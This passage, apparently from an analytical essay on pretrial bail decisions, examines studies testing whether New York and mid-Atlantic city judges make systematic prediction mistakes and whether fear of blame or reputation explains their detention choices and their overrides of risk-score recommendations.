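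The researcher must first decide which recorded facts may affect the judge's preferences. Suppose age is the only one. The judge can then have different thresholds for younger and older defendants. Other recorded facts, such as a history of missed court dates, and the judge's private information may change the judge's estimate of risk but not the threshold.

Now take all the older defendants, who share one threshold, and sort them into groups by their other characteristics. If the judge's beliefs are correct, the share of released people who miss court should be at or below the threshold in every group. By the same reasoning, the share of detained people who would have missed court should be at or above it in every group. So the decisions must satisfy this condition:

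highest rate among the released in any group ≤ threshold ≤ lowest rate among the detained in any group

If released people in one group miss court more often than detained people in another group would have if released, no threshold can satisfy both halves of the condition. The judge could have done better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second.

The rate at which detained people would have missed court is unknown, but lenient judges' records give an upper limit. Among defendants similar to a stricter judge's, the researcher counts those who missed court after a lenient judge released them, then adds everyone the lenient judge detained, assuming they would all have missed court too. Subtracting the number who missed court after the stricter judge released them from this total gives the largest possible number of the stricter judge's detainees who would have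 missed court.

Suppose a judge sees 200 older defendants, half of whom have always come to court and half of whom have missed several court dates. Lenient judges see the same mix.

| | Always came to court | Missed several dates |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| The judge releases | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, miss court | 4 (5%) | 27 (45%) |
| The judge detains | 20 | 40 |
| Lenient judges release | 95 | 80 |
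| Of these, miss court | 6 | 38 |
| Most who could miss court if all were free | 6 + 5 = 11 | 38 + 20 = 58 |
| Most who could miss court among those the judge detained | 11 − 4 = 7 (35%) | 58 − 27 = 31 (78%) |

The judge released people with poor records who missed court 45 per cent of the time, so the judge's threshold must be at least 45 per cent. But the judge also detained people with good records, of whom at most 35 per cent would have missed court, so the threshold can be at most 35 per cent, and no single threshold meets both conditions. Private information can't explain this inconsistency, because the 35 per cent ceiling already allows for the judge having picked out the worst risks in that group.

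The result depends on having some very lenient judges. If the lenient judges had released only 85 of the defendants with good records, and 5 of those had missed court, then at most 20 could have missed court: those 5 plus the 15 who were not released. Subtracting the judge's own 4 leaves up to 16 of the 20 detained defendants, or 80 per cent. A rate that high could mean the judge had excellent private information, so the test would not detect a mistake.

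The result also depends on what is assumed about judges' preferences. If a judge's threshold may vary with past attendance, it could be 50 per cent for people with poor records and 20 per cent for people with good ones. That would be a strange preference, but it would be consistent with the decisions.

### At least five of the 25 busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to the same New York arrests. After exclusions, the sample contained about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. The test covered the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Together they released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 14.6 per cent of those they released missed court.

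Sorting defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced more than 134,000 groups with about four cases in each, far too few to estimate a rate. Rambachan therefore trained a statistical model on people whom other judges had released and used it to divide defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The model's area under the curve was about 0.69, within the range of the pretrial tools in use.

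*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a University of Chicago Crime Lab report, gives the results in more detail. It uses the same data and method, and Rambachan credits the New York results to an earlier version of it, so it does not independently confirm them. Rambachan and Ludwig ran the test under four assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's preferences.

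| Facts that may affect preferences | Judges who failed, out of 25 | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 (20%) |
| Race and felony charge | 14 | 8 (32%) |

The correction matters because about one in 25 judges tested at the usual 5 per cent level should fail by chance. The widely cited finding that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the third row of the table, and amounts to five of the 25 judges tested. The 25 were among the busiest in the city, so the percentage may not hold for all 265.

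The true share could also be much higher, because a judge passes if the available data cannot prove a contradiction. A uniformly pessimistic judge also passes, as in the ranking test.

All of the largest contradictions involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the defendants in between, every judge passed. Most of the largest contradictions also involved Black defendants. In the version that allows preferences to vary with race and felony charge, this was true of 93 per cent of the judges who failed before correction. This calls for some caution because the check on case assignment showed an imbalance among young Black defendants, though the differences were very small.

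Where the data allowed an estimate, the judges who failed the test also erred in the same direction. They underreacted to differences in risk, meaning that they treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this with odds. Suppose one defendant has an 80 per cent chance of missing court and another has a 20 per cent chance. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the first is 16 times the second. A judge who believes the chances are 67 and 33 per cent puts the odds at 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, a ratio of only 4. Dividing the judge's ratio by the true one gives a quarter, and any value below one counts as underreaction.

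These judges used the most obvious warning sign, a history of missing court. Among the cases of the 25 busiest judges, 78 per cent of detained defendants had missed court before, compared with 40 per cent of released defendants. But the judges didn't separate the highest-risk defendants from the lowest-risk ones as sharply as the recorded facts would have allowed.

Rambachan then simulated replacing these judges' decisions with a statistical rule. Rambachan measured results by combining missed court dates with detentions, and compared the worst results consistent with the data. Using the rule only for the safest and riskiest fifths of defendants did at least as well as the judges, whatever the relative weight given to a needless detention, and sometimes improved results by up to 20 per cent. Using it for everyone made results up to 25 per cent worse under some of those weights. One possible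 reason is that judges have useful private information about defendants in the middle, whose risk is harder to predict from recorded facts. If so, a judge may often be right to override a score of 3 or 4, even if the same judge would do better to accept a 1 or a 6.

In one of several other versions of the test, Rambachan and Ludwig looked at the choice between release on recognizance and setting bail, to allow for mistakes about whether a defendant could pay. Between 32 and 52 per cent of judges failed. When they widened the outcome from missed court dates to any misconduct, including a new arrest, the figure rose to between 64 and 92 per cent. This higher figure may not reflect mistakes, because New York judges were supposed to be predicting missed court dates. A judge who followed that instruction would rank defendants badly by their risk of a new arrest without making a mistake about it.

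### The current charge and the fear of headlines

In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on work by Kleinberg and colleagues to argue that judges give too much weight to the current charge. They treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge is serious. Sunstein called this "current offense bias" and compared it to other mental shortcuts that lead people to overweight whatever is most vivid.

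This pattern would produce the underreaction that Rambachan found. A judge hears about the charge first, while the best predictors of missing court may lie in the defendant's history. But serious charges also attract more press coverage, so we would equally expect Sunstein's two errors from a judge who knows the risks well and fears bad press.

The raw figures don't show which of these readings is right. Among defendants who came before the 25 busiest judges, 59 per cent of those detained faced a felony charge, compared with 29 per cent of those released. Charges involving violence were slightly less common among detained defendants (36 per cent) than among released ones (41 per cent). But such charges make up about 40 per cent of these judges' cases, so they presumably include many assaults too minor for newspapers to report. Neither comparison adjusts for the defendants' records.

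The most relevant version of the test allows judges' preferences to vary with race and felony charge. It compares felony cases only with other felony cases and misdemeanours only with other misdemeanours, so a judge could fear every felony release ten times as much as every misdemeanour release and still pass. Eight of the 25 judges failed. Extra caution about felonies cannot by itself explain their decisions, whether it comes from fear of blame or a sincere view that felonies are worse.

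Eight judges failed this version, compared with six in the version with no allowance for preferences, even though allowing more preferences can in principle only make decisions easier to justify. The increase probably reflects a change in how defendants were grouped and shouldn't count as extra evidence of mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig rebuilt the predictions and the ten risk groups for each version, so the comparisons were between different sets of defendants.

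Dividing cases only into felonies and misdemeanours is also a crude way to tell which ones make the news. Suppose a judge has two felony defendants. One is charged with a brutal assault, has a steady home and has a 10 per cent chance of missing court. The other is charged with a minor burglary, has skipped court before and has a 45 per cent chance. The judge rates the harm of detention at 1, of a failed release in the assault case at 20 and of a failed release in the burglary case at 2. The judge will then detain the assault defendant if the chance of missing court is above 5 per cent, and the burglary defendant if it is above 50 per cent, so the first is detained and the second released. A judge who decides enough cases this way will fail the felony version of the test even if the judge's beliefs about risk are correct.

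Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this limitation. They describe their results as a joint test of the judge's beliefs and the assumption about preferences, so a failure could come from either. They give the example of family circumstances, which the data omit. These would undermine the conclusion if they made a defendant more likely to miss court but also made the judge more reluctant to detain that defendant, or the reverse. Details of a notorious crime could have the reverse effect if the defendant is unlikely to miss court but releasing them would cause an outcry.

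Another version of the test treats missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests as separate outcomes. Between 20 and 32 per cent of judges failed it, as before. This version still doesn't properly account for a judge who is mainly afraid of violence. Under the theorem behind the test, the judge compares the threshold with the simple sum of the expected outcomes, so one expected violent arrest counts the same as one expected missed court date. A judge who fears blame is unlikely to weigh the two equally.

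The finding of underreaction can't settle the matter, because Rambachan derives it from the same assumption about preferences. If judges base some decisions on the prospect of bad publicity, and publicity has little to do with the chance that a defendant will miss court, their decisions will follow that chance only loosely. Beliefs inferred from those decisions on the assumption that publicity doesn't matter will seem to underreact, even if the judges' actual beliefs are correct.

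Some New York City judges jailed people who were more likely to appear in court, the legal standard, than people they released. A general preference for strictness cannot explain this. Prediction mistakes are a natural explanation, particularly because the contradictions involve the defendants at the lowest and highest risk of missing court. But the test rules out only a simple version of the reputational explanation, in which blame depends on race and age, or on race and whether the charge is a felony. A version in which blame depends on the details of the crime can still explain the results.

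Asking judges for their predictions would be more direct. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in 1977–78 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and whether the defendants had reoffended was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judges predicted poorly, although reoffending over two decades would be hard for anyone to predict. They were also sentencing these defendants, so the result may not apply to bail decisions.

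### Former prosecutors and police officers

All of these cases date from before New York's bail reform, which took effect in 2020 and made release mandatory for nearly all misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. The reform also required courts to publish detailed records of first hearings. Oded Oren and a co-author used nearly 70,000 cases from these records to study whether judges' earlier careers affect their decisions, and the co-author describes the results in *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue*, published in Inquest.

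The study compared judges who had been prosecutors or police officers with judges who had no background in law enforcement or legal services. The former prosecutors and police officers were about 4 per cent more likely to order detention, and the cash bail they set was about 32 per cent higher on average. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the charge, criminal history and other factors. The city's rotating calendar also assigns cases to judges fairly randomly. Replacing one such judge for a typical ten-year term would mean about 65 fewer people detained.

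The gap was widest for violent felonies, where judges kept full discretion. For most lower-level charges, the differences in whether judges detained people or set bail largely disappeared, although former prosecutors and police officers still set higher amounts when they required bail.

Inquest suggests that reputational risk reinforces the pattern in violent cases, and that judges from law enforcement may be especially alert to it. This is an interpretation, because the study measured judges' careers, detention and bail, not their concern for reputation. The results would look the same if former prosecutors overestimated the risk of violence or sincerely cared more about preventing it. The concentration in violent felonies doesn't favour any of these explanations. The law had removed most of the choice in lesser cases, so a difference between judges with any of these causes would have appeared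 mainly where they could still choose.

The study offers some evidence on how this difference arises. If working in law enforcement gradually made people harsher, judges who had spent longer in it should be harsher. The pattern was uneven, and judges with more than twenty years of such experience were not consistently harsher than those with five. Inquest therefore leans towards selection, in which people who are already harsh go into law enforcement and later become judges. A lasting tendency to be harsh is more like a different release threshold than fear of bad publicity.

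Reputation may do more to explain why judges who had worked in legal services, many of them as public defenders, were not consistently more lenient than other judges. Inquest notes that former defenders may feel pressure to prove they are not soft on crime, which former prosecutors don't face. If so, fear of blame makes former defenders stricter than they would otherwise be, while former prosecutors follow their own views. But the legal services group also included housing and family lawyers, who may never have had strong views about bail, and including them could have hidden a real difference between former criminal defenders and other judges.

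## A mid-Atlantic city: 62 judges compared with the tool at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) covers 37,855 first bail hearings in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, with 27,503 defendants and 62 judges. Unlike the New York judges, who never saw the algorithm they were compared with, these judges all had a risk score and a recommendation, so decisions that depart from the recommendation are overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang note that the judges also have public reputations to protect, since they stand in competitive partisan elections.

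### The tool and the judge's report

The city's pretrial services agency began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s, and the version in the study dates from 2016. Staff add up points for age, age at first arrest, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, the type of charge, and whether the defendant is already on parole, probation or pretrial release. The total runs from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court and from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. Judges see each total converted to a scale from 1 to 6.

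The cut-off for detention is a new-arrest score of 6, however minor the charge, so the people recommended for detention are mostly persistent offenders. They had about 19 earlier arrests on average, compared with about 8 for everyone else, but only 18 per cent were charged with an offence against a person, compared with 45 per cent of the others.

The report given to the judge also lists facts the formula does not use, including race, sex, address, telephone number and a description of the charges. A pretrial officer can urge the judge to depart from the recommendation if a supervisor approves. Officers did this in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to ask for something stricter. In about 10 per cent of cases they noted an aggravating factor, usually a threat to the community. Angelova and colleagues coded these reports, which contain much of what the judges knew.

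### Why the release rates have to match

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. For each judge, the tool scores 60 defendants low, 20 medium and 20 high, and officials recommend releasing the low and medium groups. The true chance of misconduct is 10 per cent in the low group, 20 per cent in the medium group and 40 per cent in the high group.

| | Low released | Medium released | High released | Total released | Misconduct |
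|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 (12.5%) |
| Cautious judge | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Erratic judge | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 (16.7%) |
| Tool, releasing only 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6 (10%) |

The cautious judge's rate of 10 per cent is lower than the 12.5 per cent that the recommendations would have produced only because this judge released fewer people. The tool's rate is also 10 per cent when it releases 60. The cautious judge's 20 harsh overrides had no effect on accuracy, while the erratic judge did 6.7 percentage points worse than the tool at the same release rate.

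Comparing at equal release rates therefore removes the effect of uniform caution, whether judges are cautious because they fear blame or because they sincerely dislike crime. Frightened judges would get the same result as calm ones if both groups ranked defendants equally well.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The last row of the table requires knowing how all 60 low-score defendants would behave if released, but in a real court some of them are in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from differences between judges. They take everyone at or below a given score and plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Suppose the judges who release 80 per cent of this group have a misconduct rate of 10 per cent, and those who release 90 per cent have a rate of 11 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 12 per cent at full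 release, which is the estimate for the whole group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the same idea in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* to estimate average misconduct risk by race in New York City.

Some judges release almost everyone with a low score, so the line barely has to be extended for low-score defendants. The estimate for all defendants relies more on projection, because no court releases everyone. Angelova and colleagues repeated the exercise at nine cut-offs, which gave them a benchmark for every judge's release rate. If the tool released only the safest 69 per cent of defendants, 11.5 per cent of those released would commit misconduct. The misconduct rate would be 13.8 per cent if it released 84.5 per cent, the share it recommended for release, and 14.7 per cent if everyone were released.

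### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, misconduct among the people whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues put the difference at about 300 offences a year. They estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, 10 per cent did better, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Their December 2022 draft has the same results. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, the 90 and 10 per cent figures are unchanged, and most judges' overrides are no better than random.

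The 90 per cent is an estimate for the group after allowing for chance. In the raw data, 76 per cent of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool, but many judges heard too few cases to say confidently whether they did worse than it. The finding that a large majority did worse still holds when the researchers change how they extend the lines, join up the cut-offs or adjust for shifts, with estimates between 87 and 98 per cent.

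The comparison with random release is more surprising but much less certain. Random release would give an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent however many people the court released, since a random sample is on average as risky as the whole group. The people judges released had a rate of 15.9 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the 17 per cent of defendants who stayed in jail were safer than those who went free, with only about 9 per cent of them likely to have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1 point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7 per cent, the rate for the jailed group would be about 20 per cent, and judges would on the whole have jailed riskier people than they released. The estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than random release has a standard error of 14 points, and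 it falls to 41 per cent without the adjustment for shift and time.

(Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among those released, but it would not lower the amount of misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, about 15 would get into trouble instead of 13, because more would be free to do so.)

The misconduct rate among the people released also hardly varied with judges' strictness, even though release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent. A strict judge who detained the riskiest people should have had a clearly lower rate. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on fear of blame, because a judge who fears blame has every reason to detain the people most likely to cause a scandal.

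Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half. Among the 54 judges with enough cases in both halves, each extra point of predicted misconduct relative to the tool in the first half went with an extra 0.69 points in the second, so luck can't explain all of the differences. Either a lasting habit of misjudging risk or a lasting fear of certain kinds of publicity would produce this persistence.

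### How the overrides divide

The city's override rates, 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detention recommendations, also appear in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges made 3,784 harsh overrides and 3,142 lenient ones, so 45 per cent of overrides were lenient. The sample in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* covers some of the same period but includes more defendants who were already on pretrial release. In that sample, the tool recommended detention in 20 per cent of cases. Judges released 67 per cent of those defendants and detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing. That is 13.4 lenient and 9.6 harsh overrides per 100 cases, so 58 per cent of overrides were lenient.

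Fear of blame alone does not easily explain so many lenient overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model decisions in which departing from a recommendation carries a penalty in itself, as for a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment. The judges in this city had many visible failures after overruling such assessments. Of the defendants they released against a recommendation to detain, 29 per cent, or about 900 people, committed misconduct. Police arrested some 700 of them for a new offence, roughly a dozen per judge in three and a half years.

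The recommendation did have some influence. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Part of that drop may reflect the reputational cover the recommendation gave judges, and part may be a response to the score itself, since the number printed on the report also rises from 5 to 6 there.

Money bail complicates the count of overrides. In 82 per cent of the lenient overrides, the judge had set bail and the defendant had paid it. A judge who sets bail at $20,000 may expect the defendant to stay in jail, but then the family finds the $2,000 deposit. Harsh overrides have the reverse problem, because a low-risk defendant who pays bail counts as released in line with the recommendation, even though the tool never recommends money bail. The balance between lenient and harsh overrides depends heavily on how these defendants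 are counted, as the following calculation from the paper's figures shows.

| How to count money bail | Lenient | Harsh | Lenient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whether the defendant got out, as Angelova and colleagues do | 3,142 | 3,784 | 45% |
| As harsh wherever the tool recommended release | 3,142 | about 12,800 | 20% |
| As above, and paid bail no longer counts as lenient | about 530 | about 12,800 | 4% |

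The bottom row is what fear of blame would predict if setting bail protects a judge nearly as well as detention does. But the Milwaukee district attorney was criticized over a low bail. Judges in this city could also legally refuse release outright when no conditions would keep the public safe, and a judge who wanted only to avoid blame would have done so whenever the tool recommended detention.

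The blame account is more plausible if bad publicity depends on the charge rather than the risk score. Only 17 per cent of the lenient overrides involved an offence against a person, while nearly half involved a drug charge and 28 per cent a traffic charge. Few newspapers would make much of a driver with a long record who was released and caught driving again. But Sunstein's "current offense bias" would lead to the same overrides, because a judge with this bias sincerely takes a minor charge as a sign of low risk.

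Violent charges don't seem to explain the harsh overrides. About 49 per cent of the defendants detained against the tool's recommendation faced a charge involving violence against an adult, slightly less than the 53 per cent among those whom judges released as recommended. The two groups differed more in parole or probation status (52 per cent against 18) and homelessness (13 per cent against 3). Judges were also much more likely to override a release recommendation when the pretrial officer urged them to, detaining about 41 per cent of defendants in those cases, compared with 9 per cent in others. The officer may have told them something useful about risk, but the officer's warning was also on file, which would make a release harder to defend if it went wrong.

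### Whether the judges had other aims

To allow for judges with different priorities, Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison with other outcomes and within groups of similar defendants.

| Version | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
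| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| White defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |
| Aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |
| Felony charges | 78% | 14% |
| Other charges | 81% | 80% |

The result for violent arrests is the most informative about reputation. If a judge cared little about missed court dates but dreaded a violent crime by someone on release, and judged risk accurately, that judge's releases would lead to more missed dates but fewer violent arrests than the tool's. But nearly all judges had more violent arrests than the tool would have had, even though the tool has no separate score for violence. The New York test could not properly check for judges with these priorities.

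Angelova and colleagues also considered whether the weaker judges were giving up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. They compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About two-thirds of judges had a larger racial gap than the tool. The judges who predicted better tended to have smaller gaps, so the weaker judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for equality.

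Angelova and colleagues conclude that differing aims are unlikely to explain their results. Their evidence is convincing for aims that depend on the type of misconduct or on a broad group of defendants. But judges may also expect more blame for some releases than for others within the same group, and neither this evidence nor the New York test can rule that out. For example, a judge who fears an outcry might detain a felony defendant accused of endangering a child, who has a 4 per cent chance of a violent arrest, yet release one accused of dealing drugs, who has an 8 per cent chance. Enough decisions like these would result in more violent arrests than the tool's choices, even if the judge estimated everyone's risk accurately.

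Some details weaken this explanation. The most notorious crimes are felonies, so fear of blame should distort decisions most in felony cases. Yet only 14 per cent of judges did worse than random in felony cases, compared with 80 per cent in lesser ones. It may just be easier to beat chance among felony defendants, if they differ more in risk. Releasing someone charged with violence against a child could bring a judge very bad publicity, but such a charge had no detectable effect on release after adjustment for the risk score and the other facts in the report. Those facts included whether the officer had urged an override, so the adjustment may have hidden an effect in the most alarming cases.

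### What separated the better judges from the rest

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues add to it by dividing the judges into 19 they call high-skill and 43 they call low-skill. A judge counts as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool is below 90 per cent, so even someone who is probably worse than the tool can qualify. As a group, the 19 still beat the tool by 1.5 points, while the other 43 fell short of it by 3.5.

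The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at the same scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, then estimated what would have happened if the judges had decided as predicted. Both groups would have done slightly worse than the tool, by about the same amount. In fact, the high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions would have, and the low-skill judges did worse. Across all judges, the predictable part of their decisions accounted for about 0.5 of the 2.4 points.

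Angelova and colleagues infer that the better judges had useful private information, while the others were reacting to noise. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because they sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then set out to explain. A lucky judge is more likely to be in the high-skill group and will also seem to have known something the tool didn't. The persistence of judges' performance suggests that luck is only part of the explanation. The exercise shows fairly clearly that consistently misweighting the recorded facts, the simplest kind of prediction mistake, was a small part of the problem. It also suggests that the tool was not badly built, since a machine-learning algorithm using the same facts lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points.

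The judges' reports give some idea of what the private information was. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than similar defendants without one, while high-skill judges were only 3 points less likely. Low-skill judges also gave somewhat more weight to a missing telephone number. According to Angelova and colleagues, neither fact helps much in predicting misconduct.

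A charge of violence against an adult does predict misconduct, and the two groups of judges differed most in their response to it when the tool recommended detention. In those cases, such a charge lowered the chance of release by 15 percentage points with high-skill judges and by less than 3 with low-skill judges. The high-skill judges were therefore more cautious about violence, whatever their reasons. This is evidence against the idea that fear of violent headlines caused the low-skill judges' poor results, since that fear should have made them the more cautious group.

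Low-skill judges were also about 10 points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. The report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who set bail had to guess what the person could pay. A wrong guess may free someone the judge meant to hold, or the reverse. This can damage a judge's record even if the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate and the judge isn't concerned about reputation. But the evidence that bail itself did the harm is weak. Misconduct under high-skill judges was 4.6 points lower among people released on bail and 2.9 points lower among people released without it, and the difference between those two gaps could easily be chance.

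Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not reliably distinguish high-skill judges from the others, although New York judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were harsher than their colleagues. Only former police officers stood out. They were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates relative to the tool were about 2.5 points higher than other judges'. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. They tested several characteristics, so one could have stood out by chance, but the 2.5-point difference is too large for that to be likely.

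Between May 2021 and January 2022, after the city had stopped using the tool, 28 of the judges completed a survey. They rated how much each of 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to require money bail. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and low-skill judges put more on race. Both differences are uncertain with so few judges, but a judge who considers what a defendant can afford should at least make fewer of the mistakes about money. The other factors were things like criminal record, employment and community ties. The survey had no questions about press coverage, re-election or criticism.

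## The same city after a violent rearrest and before an election

The mid-Atlantic city's court records show how its judges behaved around two events that may have made them think about publicity and re-election. One was a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The other was an election in which some of the judges had to defend their seats. Neither event made the next defendant more dangerous, so any change in how judges treated that defendant must have come from the judges.

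### After a violent rearrest

Angelova and colleagues searched the records for hearings of defendants who had been arrested while on pretrial release and charged with homicide or a violent first-degree felony. Most of these cases involved homicide, sexual assault, aggravated assault or kidnapping. The researchers then looked at how the judge at each hearing, who was usually not the one who had released the defendant, treated unrelated defendants in the following shifts.

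Their method, an event study, lines judges up by the date of the event instead of by the calendar and allows for changes that affected everyone. Suppose a judge's release rate falls from 85 to 78 per cent after the event, while the rate among judges without such an event falls from 85 to 84 per cent. The estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points, because 1 point of the 7-point fall would have happened anyway.

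The study covers 60 judges. Nine never had such a hearing, and the other 51 worked at least four shifts before and four after their first. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' recorded characteristics, each judge's usual strictness, and the shift and time of the hearing.

Over the four shifts after the event, the release rate was 5.4 points lower on average. It fell furthest in the second shift and was back to normal by the fourth. A graph published by NBER shows that in the second shift, the release rate of low-skill judges, the 43 who probably did worse than the tool, was about 12 points below its starting point. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The figures for harsh overrides cover only defendants whom the tool recommended releasing.

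| Group | Release rate | Harsh overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −5.4 (1.7) | +5.2 (1.8) |
| Low-skill judges | −5.6 (2.2) | +5.0 (2.4) |
| High-skill judges | +0.2 (2.2) | +0.5 (3.0) |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 (2.3) | +10.6 (2.7) |
| White defendants | −0.7 (2.4) | −0.2 (2.5) |
| On probation or parole | −9.4 (3.8) | +8.9 (5.4) |
| Not on probation or parole | −3.6 (1.2) | +4.5 (1.2) |

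Judges in this city normally detained about 12 per cent of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, so a rise of 5.2 points is large.

The racial gap in release is the most reliable difference between groups. If the judges had reacted the same way to white and non-white defendants, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure is about 6 per cent for the gap between low-skill and high-skill judges, and 13 per cent for the gap by probation status.

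The main result holds up reasonably well. Release rates were not already falling before the event. Defendants seen afterwards were no riskier by their recorded characteristics, which predicted a fall in release of only 0.3 points. When Angelova and colleagues limited the comparison group to the nine judges who never had such a hearing, the estimate was 4.4 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

### A vivid memory or fear of blame

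Angelova and colleagues interpret the fall as an overreaction to a vivid event. They cite the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A judge who has just dealt with a murder charge can easily imagine the next defendant committing murder. The effect should be strongest for defendants who fit the judge's picture of a violent offender, and Angelova and colleagues use this to explain the racial gap. In this interpretation, the event raises p, the judge's belief about risk, and the extra detentions are prediction mistakes.

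Albright's account of reputational harm suggests a different reading. Albright studied Kentucky and did not apply the idea to this event, but it extends easily. A violent rearrest reminds a judge how a failed release looks to the public, so the judge expects more blame if the next one fails. M, the harm that misconduct does to the judge, therefore rises while p stays the same.

M could also rise because reading about a killing makes a judge care more about preventing another one, apart from any concern for reputation. Release rates can't distinguish this from the other two readings, and the effect would probably fade as quickly as a vivid memory.

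Release rates recovered within four shifts, which could be explained by a fading memory or by the story dropping out of the news. The quick recovery looks more like a passing state of mind than a calculation about careers, although that state of mind could include nerves about the press. A judge weighing the risk of blame should look further ahead, because someone released this week may not get into trouble for months, when the story is long forgotten. The story therefore gives the judge little reason to be stricter now than a month later. The recovery also suggests that the judges hadn't learned anything lasting about risk, because if they had, they would have stayed stricter.

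The timing is weak evidence the other way, because a vivid memory should be strongest straight after the hearing, yet the largest fall came in the second shift. Press coverage or talk in the courthouse might have built up in the meantime. But estimates for single shifts are less precise than the four-shift average, so the delay may be due to chance.

News of a killing by someone on release can reach every judge in the city. If the coverage had made all of them nervous, judges in the comparison group would have become stricter too, and much of the effect would have cancelled out. The 5.4-point effect therefore mostly reflects something particular to the judge who handled the case. That judge had read the details of the charge, which supports the vivid-memory explanation. But the judge might also have appeared in news reports about the new bail decision, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

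The judge had usually not released the suspect, so someone else would get most of the blame for the crime. A judge can still learn from what happened to a colleague. But if fear of blame were the main cause, the reaction should be strongest among the few judges who had released the suspect themselves. Angelova and colleagues do not report results for those judges separately.

All the judges faced the same voters and newspapers, yet only the low-skill ones seem to have reacted. This difference is easier to explain if low-skill judges are more easily distracted by irrelevant information, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. Fear of blame could also produce it if high-skill judges were more confident that they could defend their decisions. The difference is uncertain, especially for harsh overrides, where one this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two groups actually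 reacted alike.

The racial gap in the bail court may reflect stereotyping, or judges may expect more public anger over a crime by a non-white defendant. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) compared how judges on New York State's intermediate appeal courts voted when reappointment was near with how the same judges voted at other times. In appeals involving Black defendants heard by all-white panels, votes for the defendant fell by 49 to 52 per cent as reappointment approached. Votes in other cases did not change. Career pressure can therefore make judges harsher to Black defendants alone, so the gap in the bail court is consistent with either explanation.

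**Which recommendations they overrode.** If recommendations give judges reputational cover, a violent rearrest should lower the release threshold proportionally more for defendants recommended for detention than for those recommended for release. Suppose the rearrest doubles the blame that Judge B expected in the earlier example, from 1 to 2 if officials recommended release and from 15 to 30 if they recommended detention. With the harm of misconduct still at 5, B's threshold falls by about 14 per cent, from 1/6 to 1/7, for defendants recommended for release, and by 43 per cent, from 1/20 to 1/35, for those recommended for detention. Judges in this city normally released more than half of the defendants recommended for detention, so they could become much stricter with that group.

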